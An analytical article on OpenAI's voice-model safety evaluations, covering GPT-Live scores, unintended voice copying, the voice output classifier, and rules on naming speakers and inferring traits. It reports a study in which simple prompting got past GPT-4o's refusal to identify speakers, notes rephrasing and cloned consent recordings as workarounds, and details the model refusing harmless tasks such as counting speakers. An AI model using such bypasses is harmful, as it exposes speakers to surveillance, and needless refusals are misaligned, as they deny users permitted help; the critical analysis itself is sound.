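Higher scores in the table are better. Each cell shows the score of the older Advanced Voice Mode (AVM) model, then that of its replacement. GPT-Live-1 is the default for paying users, and GPT-Live-1 mini is the default for everyone else.

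| Category | Real prompts: AVM → GPT-Live-1 | Real prompts: AVM mini → GPT-Live-1 mini | Synthetic prompts: AVM → GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic prompts: AVM mini → GPT-Live-1 mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual content | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.97 → 0.95 | 0.76 → 0.97 | 0.85 → 0.95 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 → 0.97 | 0.60 → 0.94 | 0.63 → 0.97 | 0.63 → 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.78 → 0.84 | 0.57 → 0.84 | 0.47 → 0.81 |
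| Personal data | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.90 → 0.97 | 0.79 → 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.78 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.91 | 0.72 → 0.89 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.81 → 0.92 | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.71 → 0.96 |
| Hate | not tested | not tested | 0.87 → 1.00 | 0.82 → 0.98 |
| Gore | not tested | not tested | 0.61 → 0.97 | 0.80 → 0.96 |

GPT-Live did better in every category of the synthetic tests, often by a wide margin. On real prompts, both new models improved greatly on illicit behaviour and did better on self-harm. However, GPT-Live-1's score fell from 0.88 to 0.82 on emotional reliance (users coming to depend on the model), and GPT-Live-1 mini's fell from 0.97 to 0.95 on sexual content. OpenAI says neither decline is statistically significant.

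The card doesn't give the number of prompts, but the formula for the standard error allows a rough estimate of what this means. If each model answered *n* separate prompts, the standard error of the difference in emotional reliance would be

√((0.88 × 0.12 + 0.82 × 0.18) / n)

A drop of 0.06 would be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level only with more than about 270 prompts, and the smaller drop in sexual content would need about 740. The rise in illicit behaviour from 0.74 to 0.97 would need only a few dozen. These numbers are only a guide, because both models probably answered the same prompts, which would allow a more sensitive test. The declines may therefore be chance, or they may be real changes that the test was too small to confirm.

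Early red teaming had identified self-harm, sexual content and emotional reliance as the three areas that needed work. On real prompts, only the self-harm score then improved by more than 0.01 in either model. Sexual content had little room to improve, since the old models already scored 0.96 and 0.97. Emotional reliance had plenty of room, but its score stayed the same for one model and fell for the other.

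On synthetic prompts, emotional reliance rose from 0.72 to 0.91 for GPT-Live-1, so the two sets of tests gave opposite results. OpenAI explains such differences generally by saying that synthetic prompts present clear, deliberately constructed risks, while real users bring ambiguous requests, longer conversations and repeated attempts to push the model off course. Failures with real users can be subtler and less severe, though OpenAI still considers them important. Dependence on a chatbot probably develops over many exchanges, which would make it hard to capture in a constructed prompt, so the real prompts seem the better guide for this category.

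The two sets are complementary, as OpenAI says. User recordings contain problems that no policy writer would think of, but few examples of rare dangers. Synthetic prompts can cover rare dangers, but only if someone knows to ask for them. The recordings also come only from users who agreed to share them, and these users may talk to a chatbot about different things than those who declined.

Neither set shows how often GPT-Live misbehaves in ordinary use. OpenAI chose difficult prompts and didn't weight them by how common they are, so a score of 0.82 doesn't mean that 18 percent of such conversations go wrong. The choice of prompts also favours the new models, because OpenAI built each category of real prompts around cases that the old models were not yet handling well. A new model with as many weaknesses in different places would score better on such a test. This could explain part of the gains,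 though it's unlikely to explain all of a rise from 0.60 to 0.94. The lack of progress on emotional reliance is more striking because the test should have favoured GPT-Live there too.

GPT-Live can pass harder questions to another model, such as GPT-5.5, and OpenAI tested it with this ability because users would have it. A safe answer may therefore be partly due to the other model's training. The AVM scores come from the latest versions of the older models, so they don't measure GPT-4o as it was in August 2024.

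*One model talks another one thinks*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, points out that OpenAI compared GPT-Live only with its own predecessor, and that the company's strongest claims rest on internal benchmarks. The recordings used in the safety tests come from users, which is a good reason to keep them private. The synthetic prompts contain no one's conversations, so OpenAI could let outside researchers run them on rival voice models without exposing anybody. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a system card for a newer model, GPT-Live-1.1, but the scores in the table apply only to the two models released in July.

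Both sets of tests cover harmful content and unhealthy conversations, and the tables include no score for how GPT-Live sounds and no breakdown by accent or language. OpenAI did have people compare the new models with Advanced Voice Mode for pleasantness and conversational flow, and they strongly preferred GPT-Live. Listeners might well notice a wrong voice, but their preferences don't measure how often that happens.

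## When the model spoke in the wrong voice

Voice deviation occurs when the model speaks in a voice other than the preset the user chose. OpenAI puts it in the category "unauthorized voice generation", which includes some quite different events.

OpenAI gives the example of a user who uploads a clip of someone speaking and asks GPT-4o for a speech in that person's voice. Fraudsters already imitate people's voices with other software. According to *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026), which classifies the harms of synthetic voices, attackers first used synthetic speech to fool voice verification systems. Once programs could copy a voice they had never been trained on, attackers also began to impersonate trusted people to push through large fraudulent payments.

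The model may also imitate its user without being asked. No attacker is involved, and the victim is the user, who hears their own voice say something they never said. Accidentally switching from one preset voice to another is less serious. An actor made the other voice for ChatGPT, so the switch is mostly confusing.

OpenAI can train GPT-4o to refuse when a user asks it to impersonate someone. That doesn't help with unintended voice copying or slips between preset voices, because there is no request to refuse.

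### The "No!" clip

OpenAI published a recording with the system card of the model unintentionally copying a red teamer's voice. According to its caption, the model suddenly exclaims "No!" and then continues the sentence in a voice similar to the red teamer's. Laptop Mag's *I was excited for this new ChatGPT feature* describes a male voice changing mid-answer into a clone of the user's.

DailyAI's *GPT-4o system card highlights weird voice assistant risks* (2024) adds that the outburst was not a response to a jailbreak (an attempt to trick the model into breaking its rules) and seemed related to background noise in the tester's audio. OpenAI links noise to some cases of voice copying but doesn't mention it in connection with this recording, so that explanation is DailyAI's.

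OpenAI calls such cases rare but gives no count. It also doesn't say which phase of testing this one happened in, or whether the voice output classifier was running.

### Why a model would copy its user

OpenAI has not published a full explanation of why GPT-4o sometimes spoke in the user's voice, but the way these models generate speech suggests one. GPT-4o replies by continuing a sequence, which in a spoken conversation contains two voices taking turns. When the assistant finishes a sentence, the most natural continuation is often the user's answer. Post-training teaches the model to produce only the assistant's side and then stop. If the model misidentifies where its turn ends, it may continue with the user's side, in the user's voice.

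Text models sometimes make the same mistake and write the user's next message as well as their own. When a speech model does this, it speaks with the user's pitch and accent, because it predicts those along with the words.

On this account, GPT-4o might have begun to play the tester at the "No!" in the clip, perhaps by predicting an interruption. That is only a guess, but it would explain why the new voice continued after one word. After half a second in the tester's voice, the most recent audio in the model's context sounds like the tester, which makes more of the same voice likely.

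In a footnote, OpenAI reports that some cases correlated with short, often inaudible voice messages from the user. Users produce these in noisy surroundings, such as when using the model hands-free while driving, or when they cough. OpenAI adds that live audio requires more turns than written chat, and that these turns are more often cut short or malformed.

This fits the account above fairly well. The turn detector may mistake a cough for a complete user turn, and the model then has to answer a turn with no words in it. Such turns may be unlike most of its training examples, so it has less information for predicting whose speech comes next. But OpenAI reports only a correlation in some cases and doesn't say what happened in the others.

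Willison (2025), in *New audio models from OpenAI*, describes a related weakness in OpenAI's later transcription and text-to-speech models. These models take instructions and data in one stream, so they may mistake data for instructions. Willison was not writing about voice copying, but GPT-4o's context similarly mixes sample audio of the voice the model should use with audio of a voice it should only listen to.

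### How often another model did it

Tests of Moshi, a speech-to-speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai, give some idea of how common the problem can be. *Moshi* (2024), the paper that introduced the model, treats imitation of the user as a safety risk and reports its sample sizes, which OpenAI did not do.

The researchers generated 100 hours of conversation between Moshi and a second, synthetic speaker. They then used a speaker verification model, which turns a stretch of speech into a list of numbers called an embedding. Two recordings of one person should give similar embeddings. For each later segment of Moshi's speech, the researchers checked whether its embedding was closer to that of Moshi's first segment or the other speaker's. They left out segments that began in the first 15 seconds to avoid comparing Moshi's opening turn with itself.

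In 10,249 segments, Moshi sounded more like itself. In 133, or 1.3 percent, it sounded more like the other speaker. If segments were independent, a conversation with ten of them would have about a 12 percent chance of containing at least one such case:

1 − (1 − 0.0128)¹⁰ ≈ 0.12

Some of the 133 may be mistakes by the verification model, especially where the two voices were already alike. But the synthetic speech presumably had no coughs or background noise, so the test may have missed the conditions that OpenAI found troublesome.

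The researchers also checked whether Moshi drifted from its own voice as a conversation went on, and found no drift. Moshi kept its voice in 98.4 percent of segments that began 20 to 25 seconds into the conversation, and in 99.3 percent of those that began at 40 to 45 seconds. However, the segments that began between 20 and 45 seconds don't account for all the failures. There were 10,051 of these segments, with about 97 failures according to the reported percentages. That leaves roughly 36 failures among the other 331 segments, a rate of about 11 percent. Those segments must have begun either between 15 and 20 seconds or after 45 seconds. If they began after 45 seconds, Moshi may have drifted late in the conversation.

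The researchers conclude that giving Moshi one consistent voice during instruction tuning, a form of post-training, was enough to make it robust. OpenAI trained GPT-4o in a similar way but did not consider training sufficient.

### The safeguards in order

OpenAI began by limiting GPT-4o to preset voices, which it created with actors. It withdrew one of these voices, Sky, after a dispute in May 2024. Presets help with consent because the actors recorded their voices for this purpose. They also make it possible for a program to check GPT-4o's output by comparing it with the preset voice.

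The next safeguard is the voice sample in the system message. It gives GPT-4o an example of the chosen voice before the user speaks, and the model uses that voice from then on. This lets one network use several voices, but voice-cloning programs also work by continuing in a voice from a short sample. OpenAI could not remove the ability to clone voices because the product relies on it, so it had to teach the model which sample to follow.

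It did this in post-training, where the ideal answer in every audio example used the voice from the system message. A typical example might contain a sample of an actor's voice, a question from somebody else and an answer in the actor's voice. After many examples with different speakers, the model should learn to take its voice from the system message and only the question from the user. This makes the model very unlikely to continue in the user's voice, but doesn't rule it out.

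The last safeguard is the voice output classifier, which ends the conversation if GPT-4o's voice stops matching the chosen preset.

OpenAI doesn't disclose how the classifier compares voices. *SpeechDialogueFactory* (2025), which introduces a tool for producing synthetic conversations, describes one common method. The tool computes an embedding for each utterance and measures how closely two embeddings, *a* and *b*, point in the same direction:

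similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result, called cosine similarity, is 1 when the directions are identical and lower when they differ. By default, the tool flags a possible change of voice when the similarity between two consecutive utterances by the same character is below 0.9. A stricter threshold of 0.95 would catch closer imitations, but it would also flag more speech that is fine, because an expressive model will whisper and laugh, and the same actor can sound different when doing either.

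A voice that changes a little with every utterance could get past this tool, because each utterance would still resemble the one before. OpenAI avoids this problem by comparing GPT-4o's speech with a fixed preset.

Because the classifier checks speech during generation, it needs some audio in the wrong voice before it can recognise the problem, and the user hears that audio too unless OpenAI holds it back for that long. OpenAI doesn't say how much speech the classifier needs. Cutting the model off after a second would stop a fraudster who wants a two-minute message in someone else's voice, but that second may still be enough to upset a user who hears their own voice shouting at them.

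### Testing the claim of 100 percent

OpenAI measured the classifier's performance over whole conversations:

| Language of the conversation | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Other languages | 0.95 | 1.0 |

These results come from a sample across roughly the 20 most widely spoken languages. A recall of 1.0 means the classifier missed no deviations in the test. OpenAI says its system "currently catches 100% of meaningful deviations from the system voice" and concludes that the remaining risk is minimal.

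The test material included speech in other preset voices, clips in which GPT-4o had used a voice from the prompt, and a variety of human recordings. The clips with a voice from the prompt matter most, because they resemble the fault that testers found. Human recordings are probably easier to catch, since most people sound nothing like the chosen actor. OpenAI doesn't say how many examples of each type it used, so easy cases may have made up most of the test.

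A perfect score is hard to interpret without a sample size. If a classifier catches all *n* deviations in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. That upper limit is about one in ten for a test with 30 deviations and one in a thousand for a test with 3,000. Unintended copies were rare, so OpenAI may not have had many real ones to test on.

OpenAI also doesn't define "meaningful". The word might exclude a change of voice that lasts a fraction of a second, or a change in pitch too slight for listeners to notice. Both exclusions would be reasonable if OpenAI made them before running the test. If its staff decided afterwards that the misses didn't matter, the score would be 100 percent by definition.

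Users who already sound like the chosen preset are a difficult case for any such classifier, because a copy of their voice might be close enough to the actor's to pass. Such a copy would also be less alarming, since the user might not notice the change either, so one could fairly say the deviation isn't meaningful. But other people might still mistake the recording for the user.

In the table, recall was as high in other languages as in English, so the protection itself did not seem to get worse. But the classifier had performed unevenly across languages on the red teamers' recordings, and the table hides such differences by combining the other languages into one row. If there were 20 other languages with equal weight, 19 with a precision of 0.96 and one with a precision of 0.76, the average would be 0.95, the figure in the table. The sample also left out at least 25 or so of the testers'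 45 languages.

### What false alarms cost

A precision of 0.96 means that 4 percent of the classifier's alarms were false. The share of normal conversations it flagged is a different figure, which depends on how many of the test conversations contained a deviation, a number OpenAI doesn't publish.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of them did. In a test of 1,000 English conversations, 500 would contain a deviation, and the classifier would flag all 500. Since these make up 96 percent of its alarms, the rest follows:

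total alarms = 500 / 0.96 ≈ 521

false alarms ≈ 521 − 500 = 21

share of normal conversations flagged ≈ 21 / 500 ≈ 4.2 percent

Real deviations are much rarer than that. Suppose that one real conversation in 1,000 contains one, which is again an invented figure. Out of 100,000 conversations, the classifier would correctly stop 100. It would also stop about 4.2 percent of the 99,900 normal ones, or roughly 4,160. Only about 2 percent of its alarms would then be correct:

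100 / (100 + 4,160) ≈ 0.023

The other 98 percent would cut off people whose assistant was speaking in the right voice.

The result depends heavily on the share of test conversations that contained a deviation. The table below varies only that share, and keeps the precision at 0.96, the recall at 1.0 and the real rate at one in 1,000.

| Share of test conversations with a deviation | Normal conversations flagged | Alarms correct in real use |
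| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 percent | 0.04 percent | 70 percent |
| 10 percent | 0.46 percent | 18 percent |
| 50 percent | 4.2 percent | 2 percent |

The published precision is therefore compatible with a classifier that interrupted people by mistake either rarely or often. If it wrongly cut off 4.2 percent of conversations, someone who had one a day would lose about one a month. OpenAI would probably have noticed this before the launch, which suggests that the real rate was lower. The test may have contained fewer deviations, or the live classifier may have been less sensitive.

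OpenAI admits that its moderation may lead to over-refusals in languages other than English, with more conversations disconnected than necessary. It calls this a matter of product quality and usability and says it is working on it. If half the test conversations in each group deviated, the classifier would flag 5.3 percent of normal conversations at a precision of 0.95, about a quarter more than the 4.2 percent it would flag at 0.96. In the invented language with a precision of 0.76, it would flag almost a third of normal conversations.

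Erring towards disconnection is sensible for a company worried about impersonation, because a cloned voice may do serious harm, while a needless disconnection is annoying. But needless disconnections affect people who speak other languages to the model more than English speakers, without giving them any extra protection. A person practising Portuguese with ChatGPT may also have no idea why the call keeps ending. It is accurate to call this a usability issue, but it also means the product serves some groups of people less well than others.

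### Reports after the release

A few people have since said they heard the fault themselves. In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *Advanced voice mode cloned my voice and replied to itself as me*, a user describes a recording in which this happens after a minute and a half. Another user replies that the model had just used their voice to say something they had never said. OpenAI has not confirmed either report, but both are plausible, since the company says GPT-4o still has this weakness.

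If the recording is genuine, the classifier either missed the copied voice or stopped it only after the user had heard it. The title suggests that the voice lasted long enough to make a reply, which would be hard to reconcile with a system that catches every meaningful deviation. Two posts are too few to show how common this was among millions of users.

Developers have described similar faults in the Realtime API, OpenAI's API for live speech. In *Creepy bug of Realtime API + Function Calling*, a forum thread active in 2025, one developer writes that the AI sometimes mimics the user's voice. The same developer found that the transcript of a reply could be perfect while the audio went wrong after a few seconds, so a filter that checks transcripts would have missed the fault.

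In *Realtime API*, another developer reports that replies in Hindi changed pitch halfway through and sometimes switched from a female voice to a male one. Users of a later model complain in *Realtime API 1.5* that its tone or accent changes mid-conversation. In the system card, OpenAI concentrates on ChatGPT and doesn't say whether the voice output classifier also runs for developers, so these reports may concern a product without that safeguard.

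OpenAI has acknowledged milder changes of voice in ChatGPT. In a June 2025 release note, which Devicebase reproduces, it warned that an update to Advanced Voice Mode may cause unexpected variations in tone and pitch, more noticeable with some voices than others, and that rare unintended sounds persist. A definition of "meaningful" would clarify how much the pitch has to change before a voice counts as a different one.

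### Voice copying in GPT-Live

By 2026, OpenAI no longer treated voice cloning and impersonation as a priority, because GPT-Live complied with its policy on both by default. A classifier would then be a backup for the rare cases in which the model did not comply.

OpenAI does not say how many attempts the testers made, so they could easily have missed a fault that occurs once in several thousand conversations. "Voice cloning and impersonations" may also refer mainly to requests, and a model can refuse every request to imitate a celebrity but still slip into its user's voice after a cough.

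GPT-Live might be less prone to such accidents because it listens and speaks at the same time, so it doesn't have to treat a noise as a complete turn. But Moshi also listens while it speaks, and it still sometimes sounded more like the other speaker.

OpenAI still lets the model use only preset voices in ChatGPT. CMOtech US reports that, according to the company, GPT-Live uses a fixed set of predefined voices, with safeguards against imitating real people. *One model talks another one thinks* puts the number of voices at nine.

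### Custom voices for developers

OpenAI has relaxed the preset-only rule for companies that build their own products with its models. In March 2025, it was still exploring ways for developers to bring their own voices, according to its *Introducing our next generation audio models*. The Decoder reported at the time that developers could neither create new voices nor clone existing ones. By December 2025, OpenAI was offering Custom Voices to eligible customers, according to Salama (2025), in *Updates for developers building with voice*. GPT-Live-1 reached developers on 10 September 2026, and OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) directs those who want a custom voice for it to the sales team.

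To copy a real voice, a customer now needs two recordings. In the first, the speaker reads a fixed sentence, available in 16 languages, stating that they own the voice and consent to OpenAI's use of it. The second is a sample of up to 60 seconds for the model to imitate. OpenAI rejects the request if the recordings are not of the same person. An organisation can create at most 20 voices this way.

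This procedure should stop someone from uploading a clip of a politician along with a recording of themselves reading the consent sentence. It may be less effective against someone with another cloning program, which could generate the sentence in the politician's voice. Fooling voice checks was one of the earliest uses of synthetic speech software, as *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* points out. Limiting the feature to approved customers therefore probably provides much of the protection, because OpenAI at least knows who they are.

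All API customers can also create a voice for GPT-Live from a written description, such as "a calm, reassuring adult voice". This requires no recording or proof of consent. OpenAI forbids children's voices and tells customers not to ask for a voice that imitates a named person or fictional character. It also warns that the resulting voices may not be unique. A customer could presumably describe a celebrity's accent, pitch and rasp without naming the celebrity, but it is unclear how closely the resulting voice could match a particular person's.

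With custom voices, a program that looks for deviations has to compare the model's speech with the voice the customer has chosen. It can still detect when the model starts to copy a caller, but it can't determine whether the customer had any right to the chosen voice, because the model's speech would match a stolen voice just as well. OpenAI has to check that right when the customer creates the voice.

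OpenAI has also made its synthetic speech easier to identify afterwards. Since 31 July 2026, supported audio from GPT-Live has carried a SynthID watermark, a hidden signal in the sound, and OpenAI offers a public tool that detects it. This could help someone who receives a suspicious recording, if they think to check it and the watermark survives. Kyutai's researchers did not test SynthID, but they found that another watermark, Audioseal, did not survive compression with their own audio software. For ten-second clips, the average detection score fell from 0.9999 to 0.08, about the same as for unwatermarked speech.

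## Naming speakers and guessing their traits

Users can ask GPT-4o three easily confused kinds of question about the speaker in a recording. They can ask it to name someone from the voice alone, such as a stranger recorded on a train. They can ask for a name that can be worked out from the words, because the speaker quotes a famous speech or introduces herself. They can also ask for a description, such as the speaker's accent, age or occupation. OpenAI has a different rule for each kind and trained GPT-4o to follow them during post-training. OpenAI doesn't mention a separate backup classifier like the one it built to catch imitated voices.

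### When the model may give a name

OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify speakers by the sound of their voice, because doing so could enable surveillance and reduce privacy. OpenAI worries most about private individuals, but the rule also covers famous people. If a celebrity says a random sentence, the model should not name them, even though millions of people would recognise the voice. OpenAI is also concerned about obscure recordings of public figures, because the model often can't distinguish a politician's speech from a secret recording of the same politician at dinner.

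GPT-4o should answer "Abraham Lincoln" when asked who said "four score and seven years ago", even if a stranger recites the words. OpenAI calls this identifying the speaker, which is a little confusing because Lincoln is not the person in the recording. The answer shows who wrote the words and reveals nothing about the person reciting them. A text chatbot could give the same answer from a transcript.

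The paper version of the system card also allows GPT-4o to answer if the audio contains content that explicitly identifies the speaker. The web version leaves this out. So if a caller begins "Hi, this is Maria from the dentist", the model may identify the caller as Maria. Saying that the caller gives her name as Maria would be safer, since a fraudster could give any name, but OpenAI doesn't say how the model should word such answers.

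The word "explicitly" leaves some cases unclear. For example, a speaker might mention his second term as governor and a bridge he opened without giving his name. A well-informed reader could identify him from a transcript, so naming him wouldn't depend on his voice, but the rule doesn't clearly permit it.

### Privacy and needless refusals

OpenAI scored an early version of GPT-4o and the released one on both kinds of request:

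| Correct behaviour | Early model | Released model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse to name someone from their voice | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Name the person behind a famous quotation | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The table shows gains of 15 and 13 points, but OpenAI describes them as 14 and 12. Rounding can explain the difference. For example, scores of 0.834 and 0.976 differ by 14.2 points but would appear in the table as 0.83 and 0.98, which are 15 points apart. Similarly, a rise from 0.704 to 0.826 is 12.2 points but would appear as 13.

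In 100 requests to name a speaker that it should refuse, the early model would wrongly attempt a name about 17 times and the released model about twice. Wrong refusals to name the speaker of a famous quotation fell proportionally less, from about 30 in 100 to 17. OpenAI concludes that the model will almost always refuse correctly but may sometimes fail to identify the speaker of a famous quotation.

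This imbalance makes sense if naming a stranger does more harm than refusing a history question. Let *q* be the probability that a request is really about a quotation, *N* the harm of wrongly naming someone and *R* the harm of wrongly refusing. Answering is then the better choice only if

q · R > (1 − q) · N, or q > N / (N + R)

If wrongly naming someone is nine times as bad as wrongly refusing, the model should answer only when it is more than 90 percent sure that answering is correct, so it would refuse to identify a quotation it recognised with 85 percent confidence. Training that penalises wrong naming more heavily than wrong refusal should also make GPT-4o refuse more often, even if it doesn't make this calculation.

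Both scores rose, so the released model was better at telling the two kinds of request apart, and not just more reluctant to answer.

A 2 percent failure rate is low for one request, but someone who tried ten times would have about an 18 percent chance of getting at least one answer if the attempts were independent. In practice, some recordings or phrasings will be harder to refuse than others. The answer may also be wrong, which protects the speaker but could cause trouble for whoever the model names instead.

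### What a refusal can hide

*The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple prompting could bypass GPT-4o's refusal to identify speakers. This let the researchers test what the model could do when it answered.

The researchers collected recordings of 12 public figures from YouTube videos that appeared after the summer of 2024, later than GPT-4o's training data, so the model could not have memorised the clips. They also removed every clip in which GPT-4o could name the speaker from the transcript alone. When it gave an answer for the remaining clips, GPT-4o correctly named Donald Trump every time, Kamala Harris 72 percent of the time, the YouTuber Grant Sanderson 70 percent of the time and the poet Ocean Vuong 11.5 percent of the time. Its average accuracy across the 12 people was about 51 percent.

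The refusal rate for each person was between 1.5 and 16 percent, far below the 98 percent OpenAI reported. The two results are compatible, because OpenAI doesn't say whether its test included attempts to get around the refusal. The training seems to have taught GPT-4o to refuse without removing the underlying ability.

That ability probably doesn't extend to most private individuals. To name a voice, the model must have learned it together with a name, which is likely for a president and unlikely for somebody's neighbour. People who host a small podcast or speak at council meetings may fall in between.

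But a voice can identify a private person even if the model never gives a name. Someone with an anonymous voicemail and a recording of a colleague could ask GPT-4o whether the speakers are the same person. Engineers call this speaker verification, and OpenAI's rule about naming people doesn't mention it.

In *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave the model two sets of such questions. GPT-4o tended to refuse one set and answer the other, although both required essentially the same comparison. The researchers suspect that the wording of the instructions or the audio quality caused the difference. A safeguard that depends on such details is weak because an attacker can rephrase the question.

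GPT-4o behaved more consistently in *SEA-SpeechBench* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests in 11 languages used in Southeast Asia. It refused 89.5 percent of the questions about whether two clips had the same speaker, and answered the rest correctly. The researchers suspect that a privacy policy caused the refusals. The correct answers suggest that the model can compare voices, but it may have answered only the easiest pairs.

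### Claims about a speaker

OpenAI divides descriptions of a speaker into two categories. Its examples of ungrounded inferences, which audio alone cannot support, are claims about a speaker's:

- race
- socioeconomic status or occupation
- religious beliefs
- personality traits
- political attributes
- intelligence
- appearance, such as eye colour or attractiveness
- gender identity
- sexual preference
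- criminal history

GPT-4o should refuse to make such claims. OpenAI warns that they can lead to allocative harms, in which people lose opportunities such as a job or a loan, and representational harms, in which a system reinforces a demeaning view of a group.

OpenAI uses the term "sensitive trait attribution" for claims about a speaker that audio could plausibly support, such as their accent or nationality. The model should hedge these claims, as in "Based on the audio, they sound like they have a British accent." OpenAI still sees risks in such answers, including surveillance and worse service for people with certain voices. It also published a recording from early testing in which a jailbreak led the model to attribute a sensitive trait.

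The hedge makes clear that the answer is an impression based on the audio. This helps a person who is curious about an accent, and may stop them from treating the answer as fact. It does little against surveillance, because a program that sorts 10,000 phone calls by accent can ignore everything in the answer except "British".

OpenAI combined the two rules in one score, which rose from 0.60 for the early model to 0.84 for the released one. The released model therefore still got about one answer in six wrong, but the score doesn't show which kinds of mistakes the model made. It may have guessed at someone's intelligence, refused to describe an accent, or described one without hedging.

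If *w* is the share of questions that the model should refuse, *u* its accuracy on those questions and *s* its accuracy on the others, then

accuracy = w · u + (1 − w) · s

If the test had equal numbers of ungrounded questions and questions about accent or nationality, an accuracy of 0.84 could mean that the model refused every ungrounded question and got 68 percent of the accent and nationality questions right. It could also mean that the model answered every accent and nationality question properly but made unfounded claims on 32 percent of the ungrounded ones. A privacy lawyer would much prefer the first model, while someone practising an accent would prefer the second. If 84 percent of the questions were ungrounded, a model that refused everything would also have scored 0.84.

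OpenAI reported refusals and answers separately for speaker identification, so it could presumably have done the same here. Red teamers tested speaker identification and sensitive traits again in 2026 for GPT-Live, but its model card has no score for either.

### What the released model refused

Independent tests roughly indicate where the errors occur. Lin and colleagues ran the version of GPT-4o available to developers in October 2024 on a benchmark of 180 audio tasks. They counted refusals by searching for words such as "sorry" and by asking another language model to judge each answer.

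GPT-4o refused almost every request to classify a speaker's age or gender. It also declined to judge from a cough whether someone had Covid-19. But it answered questions about emotion, accent and language, often better than other audio models. This pattern fits OpenAI's rules fairly well, if guesses about age and gender count as ungrounded.

However, GPT-4o also refused some harmless tasks, such as counting the speakers in a recording. This refusal would not benefit a deaf user who wants to know how many people are in a conversation. It refused to detect faked audio too, although detecting it could have helped a possible victim of fraud.

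Some of these refusals may have had nothing to do with privacy. GPT-4o also refused to track the beat of a piece of music or name its key, and Lin and colleagues speculate that OpenAI had trained it to avoid tasks it would probably get wrong. When they asked it to pick from several options how far away a speaker was, it refused about nine times in ten, but it refused much less often when asked for an approximate range. On another benchmark, with 10,000 questions about speech, music and other sounds, it refused only about 1 percent, so it was not refusing audio tasks in general. But a refusal alone isn't enough to tell which rule GPT-4o was following, if any.

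*HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on eight personal traits, using more than 22,000 real recordings, mostly from public lectures. The correct answers came from speakers' biographies and other records. GPT-4o's audio model refused more than any other model overall. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reused recordings for five of the traits and again found GPT-4o unusually cautious. It refused 44.7 percent of the questions, while several other models refused less than 1 percent.

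The table compares GPT-4o's refusals with OpenAI's rules. Some traits don't appear in OpenAI's lists, so the second column is partly interpretation.

| Trait | What OpenAI's rules imply | Refused in HearSay | Refused in VoxSafeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight | Refuse, as appearance | 100% | 92% |
| Income | Refuse, as socioeconomic status | 94% | 98% |
| Education | Probably refuse, as socioeconomic status | 65% | 21% |
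| Social stratum | Refuse, as socioeconomic status | 49% | 17% |
| Gender | Unclear, since only gender identity is listed | 63% | Not tested |
| Accent | Answer with a hedge | 54% | Not tested |
| Age | Unclear | 26% | Not tested |
| Health | Unclear | 20% | 11% |

GPT-4o refused more than half the questions about accent, which it should have answered. It should have refused questions about both income and social stratum, which belong to the same category in OpenAI's rules, but in VoxSafeBench it refused almost all the questions about income and only about one in six about social stratum. Perhaps its training examples included the word "income" but not "social stratum."

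The HearSay figures probably understate how often GPT-4o avoided answering. It refused 63 percent of the questions about gender and answered 4 percent correctly. Random guesses between male and female would have been right half the time, so most of the remaining third were probably evasive replies that the judge counted neither as refusals nor as correct answers. On health, by contrast, GPT-4o seems to have made real guesses, since it was right in about 44 percent of the cases it didn't refuse, close to the results of other models.

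The benchmarks' results for education and social stratum also differ widely, which shows how much the set-up matters. VoxSafeBench reminded the models that the right response might depend on who was speaking and how, which may have encouraged GPT-4o to take the speaker's voice into account. The two teams also used different programs to judge the answers. Both tested the model through OpenAI's developer service, so the results may not match what ChatGPT users experienced.

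### Age, gender, illness and other hard cases

A person's voice is real but imprecise evidence of their age. A hedged answer such as "they sound middle-aged" would fit OpenAI's definition of sensitive trait attribution, but Lin and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always refused to give one. Refusing spares people from being told they sound old, but an assistant should sometimes consider age. Wang and colleagues' VoxSafeBench included harmless requests that call for a different answer if a child makes them, such as how to drill holes in a wall with a power drill. GPT-4o answered all of them directly, without mentioning that the speaker sounded like a child.

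When the researchers asked GPT-4o whether the speaker was a child or an adult, it was right 57.5 percent of the time. It may be poor at recognising children's voices, or its training not to state ages may have kept it from answering correctly. A developer who teaches a model never to mention age still has to make sure it treats children differently from adults.

A recording can't establish a speaker's gender identity, which is how they understand themselves. But someone who asks whether a man or a woman is speaking usually wants to know how the voice sounds, and the nine open-source models in Wang and colleagues' HearSay benchmark matched the recorded gender 93 percent of the time on average. When the researchers told six models not to infer personal attributes, refusals for income rose from 28 percent to almost 100 percent on average, but refusals for gender stayed at about 1 percent. GPT-4o's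 much higher refusal rate for gender therefore probably reflects specific training.

Refusing to guess a speaker's gender avoids an upsetting mistake when the person's voice doesn't match their gender, but it also withholds something obvious from a deaf user who is trying to follow a conversation. An answer like "the voice sounds female, but that doesn't establish the speaker's gender" would arguably serve both better.

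Illness appears in neither of OpenAI's lists. Declining to diagnose Covid-19 from a cough was sensible, because every audio model that Lin and colleagues compared did worse than random guessing at it. But GPT-4o did better than the other models at detecting a stutter, which is plainly audible. By OpenAI's definition, the model should refuse to diagnose the cough and give a hedged answer about the stutter. A speaker might still object if a program pointed out their stutter to an employer.

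Emotion is also missing from the lists, although the red teamers examined how the model perceived it. Responding to a user's tone is one of the main reasons to build a speech-to-speech model, so a general ban on inferring emotion would make little sense. As He and colleagues explain, the European Union's AI Act instead prohibits AI systems from inferring people's emotions in workplaces and schools, with narrow exceptions such as medical use.

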